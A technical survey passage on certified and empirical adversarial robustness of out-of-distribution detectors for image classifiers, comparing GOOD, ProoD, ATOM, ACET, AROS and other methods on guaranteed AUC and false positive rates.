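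The detector alone does better in the worst case. A rule that accepts 95% of inputs at random has a false positive rate of 95% under any attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector's guaranteed rate is about ten points lower than this for house numbers and classrooms, but higher for smoothed noise. On Restricted ImageNet, the detector provably rejects about a third of the attacked flowers, aircraft and cars. But it accepts more than half of these images when they are unaltered, while ProoD accepts 18.5% of the flowers and almost none of the aircraft or cars.

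A detector can have a good guaranteed AUC but a useless threshold. In a hypothetical example, 18 of 20 in-distribution images score 0.95 and the other two score 0.45 and 0.40. Four unrelated images have proven upper bounds of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The 18 high-scoring images are certain to outrank all four, so the guaranteed AUC is 18/20, or 90%. But accepting 95% of the in-distribution images requires a threshold of 0.45. All four upper bounds are above it, so the guaranteed false positive rate is 100%. Rejecting one more in-distribution image would allow a threshold of 0.95 and reduce the guaranteed rate to zero.

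The detector for Restricted ImageNet shows the same effect on unaltered smoothed noise. Its AUC is 81.0% because the noise usually scores lower than the animal photographs, but the detector still accepts every noise image at the 95% threshold.

In ProoD, uncertainty about the class of an in-distribution image lowers the threshold further. Suppose the least confident 5% of CIFAR-10 images have a joint confidence below 0.6, making 0.6 the threshold. Certifying a rejection then requires that the detector's in-distribution probability provably stay at or below 0.56 throughout the ball. ProoD's bias shift of 3 has already multiplied the detector's odds by 20, so the limit before the shift is only 0.06.

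### When a guaranteed AUC implies a useful threshold

A sufficiently high guaranteed AUC does ensure something at the 95% threshold. Let $A$ be the guaranteed AUC and $F$ the guaranteed false positive rate. The lowest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images fall below the threshold, so they lose to every unrelated image whose upper bound is at or above it. These lost pairs make up a share $0.05\,F$ of all pairs, and hence

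$$1 - A \ge 0.05\,F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F \le 20\,(1-A).$$

If the guaranteed AUC is 95% or lower, the inequality allows a false positive rate of 100%. Above 95%, the limit falls quickly. The house-number classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with GOOD-100 has a guaranteed AUC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 photographs at a radius of 0.03, so its guaranteed false positive rate is at most 54%. Against classroom photographs, its guaranteed AUC is 98.9% and the limit is 22%. Their digit classifier has a guaranteed AUC of 99.4% against grey CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.3, so the limit is 12%.

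Meinke and colleagues write that no current method can give non-trivial bounds on the false positive rate under attack. Their experiments support this for classifiers of CIFAR images and Restricted ImageNet, but GOOD's earlier results on digits and house numbers are exceptions. A developer could act on GOOD's guarantees for those two classifiers if the unrelated inputs were known to be ordinary photographs. The guarantees would not protect the digit classifier against letters or the house-number classifier against smoothed noise, where the guaranteed AUCs are much lower.

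### A score that ignores the image

Meinke and colleagues also describe ProoD's guaranteed AUCs, which are all above zero, as non-trivial on all datasets. But a detector that gives every input the same score has an AUC of 50% when ties count as half a win, and no attack can lower it. ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 46.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is below this baseline. On Restricted ImageNet, all of its guaranteed AUCs are above it.

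The two papers avoid this comparison by counting ties as losses, which gives a constant score an AUC of zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues had good reason to do so, because some classifiers are so confident that their confidence on most in-distribution images rounds to exactly 100%. Without a proof, the only upper bound on an unrelated image's confidence is also 100%, so most pairs would be ties. If each tie counted as half a win, such a classifier could have a guaranteed AUC near 50% without any proof of robustness.

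The strict rule excludes constant scores, but a detector that draws a new random number for each image still reaches an AUC of 50%, with or without an attack, because ties practically never occur. This holds as long as the attacker gets only one try per image. A guaranteed AUC of 46.1% is better than no guarantee, but in the worst case the detector does no better than one that ignores the image.

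ProoD looks better when its clean and guaranteed AUCs are considered together. A developer could also get a guarantee by choosing at random, once, between an outlier exposure classifier and a detector that returns random numbers. To match ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 46.1% in expectation, the developer would have to choose the random detector with a probability of 92%. The expected clean AUC would then be about 53%, compared with 89.8% for ProoD. ProoD therefore achieves more than this simple mixture could, even where its guaranteed AUC is below 50%.

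### The re-attacks on ATOM and ACET

The main argument for weak guarantees is that models without guarantees may be much less robust than they look. Earlier work had reported four ATOM and ACET models as nearly perfectly robust. The table gives their adversarial AUCs, in percent, under Meinke and colleagues' attacks at a radius of 0.01.

| Model and task | Clean accuracy | Other CIFAR dataset | House numbers (SVHN) | Classrooms | Smoothed noise |
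|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 95.20 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.48 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 75.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 74.43 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Without an attack, ATOM's CIFAR-10 model distinguishes images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. A developer who trusted the original evaluation would therefore not have known that an attack could lower the AUC to 8.6%.

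Only the ACET model for CIFAR-10 withstood the attacks well. Its adversarial AUC of 80.5% against CIFAR-100 is nearly twice that of a ProoD model with the same training out-distribution, though its clean accuracy is four points lower. It may really be more robust than ProoD, since failing to find a successful attack is some evidence of robustness, but no known proof comes close to confirming the 80.5%.

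The result was also hard to reproduce. When Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET using OpenImages, a different architecture and a radius of 0.01, its adversarial AUC was only 4.0% against CIFAR-100 and 4.6% against house numbers. They changed several things at once, so the cause is unclear. They report that ACET and ATOM training is inconsistent and sometimes produces almost no robustness.

### Why flat regions defeat gradient attacks

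A model's output is often flat around unrelated images, so a gradient attack needs a starting point where the gradient is not zero. Random starting points help little when the image has many pixels. Suppose an attack can raise the confidence only by switching on a neuron that is off at the original image. This neuron adds up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, half with a weight of $+1$ and half with a weight of $-1$. The attacker changes the neuron's input most by moving every value in the right direction by the full radius. A random starting point moves about half of the values the wrong way, so most of the changes cancel and the typical net change is only about 1% of the maximum. If the neuron switches on at 10% of the maximum, random starts will practically never switch it on, even though moving every value in the right direction by more than 10% of the radius would.

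Meinke and colleagues therefore chose some starting points deliberately. They made one by moving every pixel towards mid-grey and kept others very close to the original image. They also used an attack that needs no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered images. For digits, Bitterwolf and colleagues increased the contrast as far as the ball allowed, because this often led to points with a usable gradient. Their attack halved its step size whenever a step failed to raise the confidence, since a long step could land back in a flat region.

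A certificate makes it possible to check how well such an attack worked. On ProoD, the attacks came within 1.4 points of the guaranteed AUC, so they were nearly optimal. For the retrained GOOD-80 on house numbers, the adversarial AUC is 76.8% but the guaranteed AUC is 43.4%, so the bound may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both. Meinke and colleagues suspect that GOOD is harder to attack because the attacker must raise confidence in what is essentially a random class.

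ATOM and ACET have no useful lower bound to compare with the attack. An attack that comes close to the optimum on ProoD may still fail on them.

### AROS and other recent defences

Newer defences have much higher reported AUCs under attack than certified methods can guarantee. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) introduced AROS, a detector that needs no unrelated images for training. They first train a classifier on attacked in-distribution images, then fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's embeddings, which are the classifier's internal features. They draw artificial unrelated examples from the low-density regions of these distributions.

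AROS then passes each embedding through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer in which the embedding $z$ changes over time according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z).$$

Training pushes in-distribution and artificial unrelated embeddings toward separate stable equilibrium points, where $h(z) = 0$ and small displacements shrink over time. For example, a one-dimensional displacement $u$ that follows $du/dt = -2u$ falls from 0.1 to about 0.002 after two units of time. A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the two groups apart and produces the detection score.

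Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both in-distribution and unrelated images at a radius of 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the task and CIFAR-100 as the unrelated images, AROS had an AUC of 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% under a gradient attack with 1,000 steps and 10 random starts. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, lowered the AUC to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. With the two datasets swapped, the AUC was 74.3% without an attack and 65.2% under the adaptive attack.

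AROS also did well at a single threshold. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate rose only from 39.3% to 45.2% under the 1,000-step attack. Against house numbers, it rose from 15.5% to 27.0%. If these figures are close to the true worst case, AROS offers far more usable protection than ProoD.

The stability theory behind AROS does not prove that its guarantees are strong enough to act on. The theorem guarantees that displacements die out within some neighborhood of an equilibrium point, but gives no size for that neighborhood. It also applies to displacements of the embedding, and AROS has no proven limit on how far a small change to the pixels can move the embedding. The training loss encourages stability at the training examples but does not verify it for new images.

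An experiment that removed parts of AROS gives another reason for caution. Without the stability terms in the loss, the AUC under attack for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 17.6%, compared with 80.1% for the full method. With the stability terms but a classifier never trained on attacked images, it was still 56.7%. Attacks can usually move such a classifier's features a long way. If they can make a chimpanzee's features match a dog's, no later layer can tell the two apart. An attack that directly tries to match the features would therefore help test whether the stability layer provides robustness or only makes the score hard to attack.

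The title of *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) names the same possible problem in this family of networks, but the paper predates AROS and so did not test it.

Other recent empirical results are mixed. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents SaGD, which was tested on CIFAR-10 with attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Extending an adaptive gradient attack from 100 to 1,000 steps did not significantly change SaGD's performance. At a perturbation intensity of 16, presumably 16/255, its AUC fell by 6.72% and its false positive rate at 95% doubled. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who developed HALO in 2025, describe robust detection on CIFAR-100 as "still far from solved". In 2026, Stoica and colleagues found that adding ROSS to a detector based on ordinary confidence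 raised its AUC on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 3.76% to 52.65%, but its false positive rate at 95% was still 89.83%.

### Comparing attacks with proofs

All results in the next table are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, in percent.

| Method | Unrelated test images | Images attacked | Attack | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | Unrelated | Several, with and without gradients | 41.0 | 39.2 |
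| GOOD-80, retrained | CIFAR-100 | Unrelated | Several, with and without gradients | 51.6 | 37.5 |
| ROSS with ordinary confidence | Average of several collections | Unrelated | 40 gradient steps | 52.65 | None |
| HALO | Average of five collections | Unrelated | 40 gradient steps | 77.7 | None |
| HALO | Average of five collections | Both | 40 gradient steps | 58.8 | None |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | Both | Adaptive AutoAttack | 76.4 | None |

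The tests of ProoD and AROS use the same unrelated images at the same radius, but the AROS test is harder because the attacker also alters in-distribution images. ProoD's worst-case AUC is provably between 39.2% and 41.0%. AROS's is at most 76.4% and could be much lower, so the results make it likely that AROS is more robust but do not prove it. Comparing 39.2% directly with 76.4% would be misleading because the first is a lower bound and the second is an upper bound.

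Comparing one method's guaranteed AUC with another's AUC under the same kind of attack is conclusive only when the guaranteed AUC is higher, as it is when ProoD is compared with outlier exposure.

The averages for HALO and ROSS are not directly comparable with the results against CIFAR-100 alone, since some of the other datasets are easier to separate from CIFAR-10. Mirzaei and Mathis point out that two earlier methods, ATD and RODEO, had looked more robust in tests that pooled several datasets, including handwritten digits. Another method, ALOE, was originally tested against attacks with a radius of only 1/255. In Mirzaei and Mathis's own comparison, ALOE's clean and attacked AUCs on two datasets are exactly the same for the CIFAR-10 task as for the CIFAR-100 task, and the same is true of ATD. This looks like a copying error and makes the averages for those two methods unreliable.

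### Whether confidence can measure novelty

Even a perfect certificate doesn't show that the certified score measures the right thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence measures whether a model is unsure about the class, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A network that has learned only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features the network uses to tell trucks from cars.

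Detectors can also mistake in-distribution images for out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unrelated ones with an AUC of only about 60%. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, logit-based methods had an average false positive rate above 60% at a 95% true positive rate, without any attack.

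Using internal features instead of confidence does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard feature-based method to detect dogs. Its AUC was 53.7%, close to chance, because training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. In another test, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and unrelated images, which gave it information that a real detector would lack. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUC was more than five points below perfect separation.

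A robustness certificate only bounds how much a small perturbation can change the score, so it does not resolve this objection. If an unaltered image of a chimpanzee already gets a high score, no valid certificate can prove that the score is low. Even a certified low score does not show whether the image is unrelated to the task or an ambiguous member of it.

ProoD partly answers the objection. Its detector learns directly to separate in-distribution images from unrelated ones, instead of inferring novelty from uncertainty about the class. But ProoD's final score combines the detector's estimate with the classifier's confidence. Suppose a photograph shows both a cat and a dog. The detector gives it a 99% probability of being in-distribution, and the classifier gives each animal 50%, so its final score is about 0.50. A chimpanzee with a detector probability of 60% and a classifier confidence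 of 90% gets 0.58. ProoD ranks the chimpanzee higher, even though the detector alone would rank the two images correctly.

Mixing these two kinds of uncertainty probably contributes to ProoD's poor guarantees at the 95% threshold. Ambiguous in-distribution images lower the threshold that an attack on an unrelated image has to exceed. The detector alone does not have this problem with ambiguous classes, and its guaranteed false positive rate is lower on seven of the eight collections in the first table.

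Li and colleagues consider an extra class for unrelated inputs the most natural remedy, provided its training examples resemble the inputs the system will receive. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unrelated inputs. It correctly treated bottles and cans as unrelated, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was trained to recognize. ProoD's detector also depends on its training examples, though they are far more numerous and varied.

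Training a classifier to be uncertain about unrelated images may also harm its performance on shifted ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and also lowered it on ordinary test images. Meinke and colleagues used a different training out-distribution and found almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, so the size of the effect depends on the setup. ProoD trains its classifier with the same kind of loss function, so it could lose accuracy on blurred or foggy photographs even though it keeps nearly all of its accuracy on clean ones.
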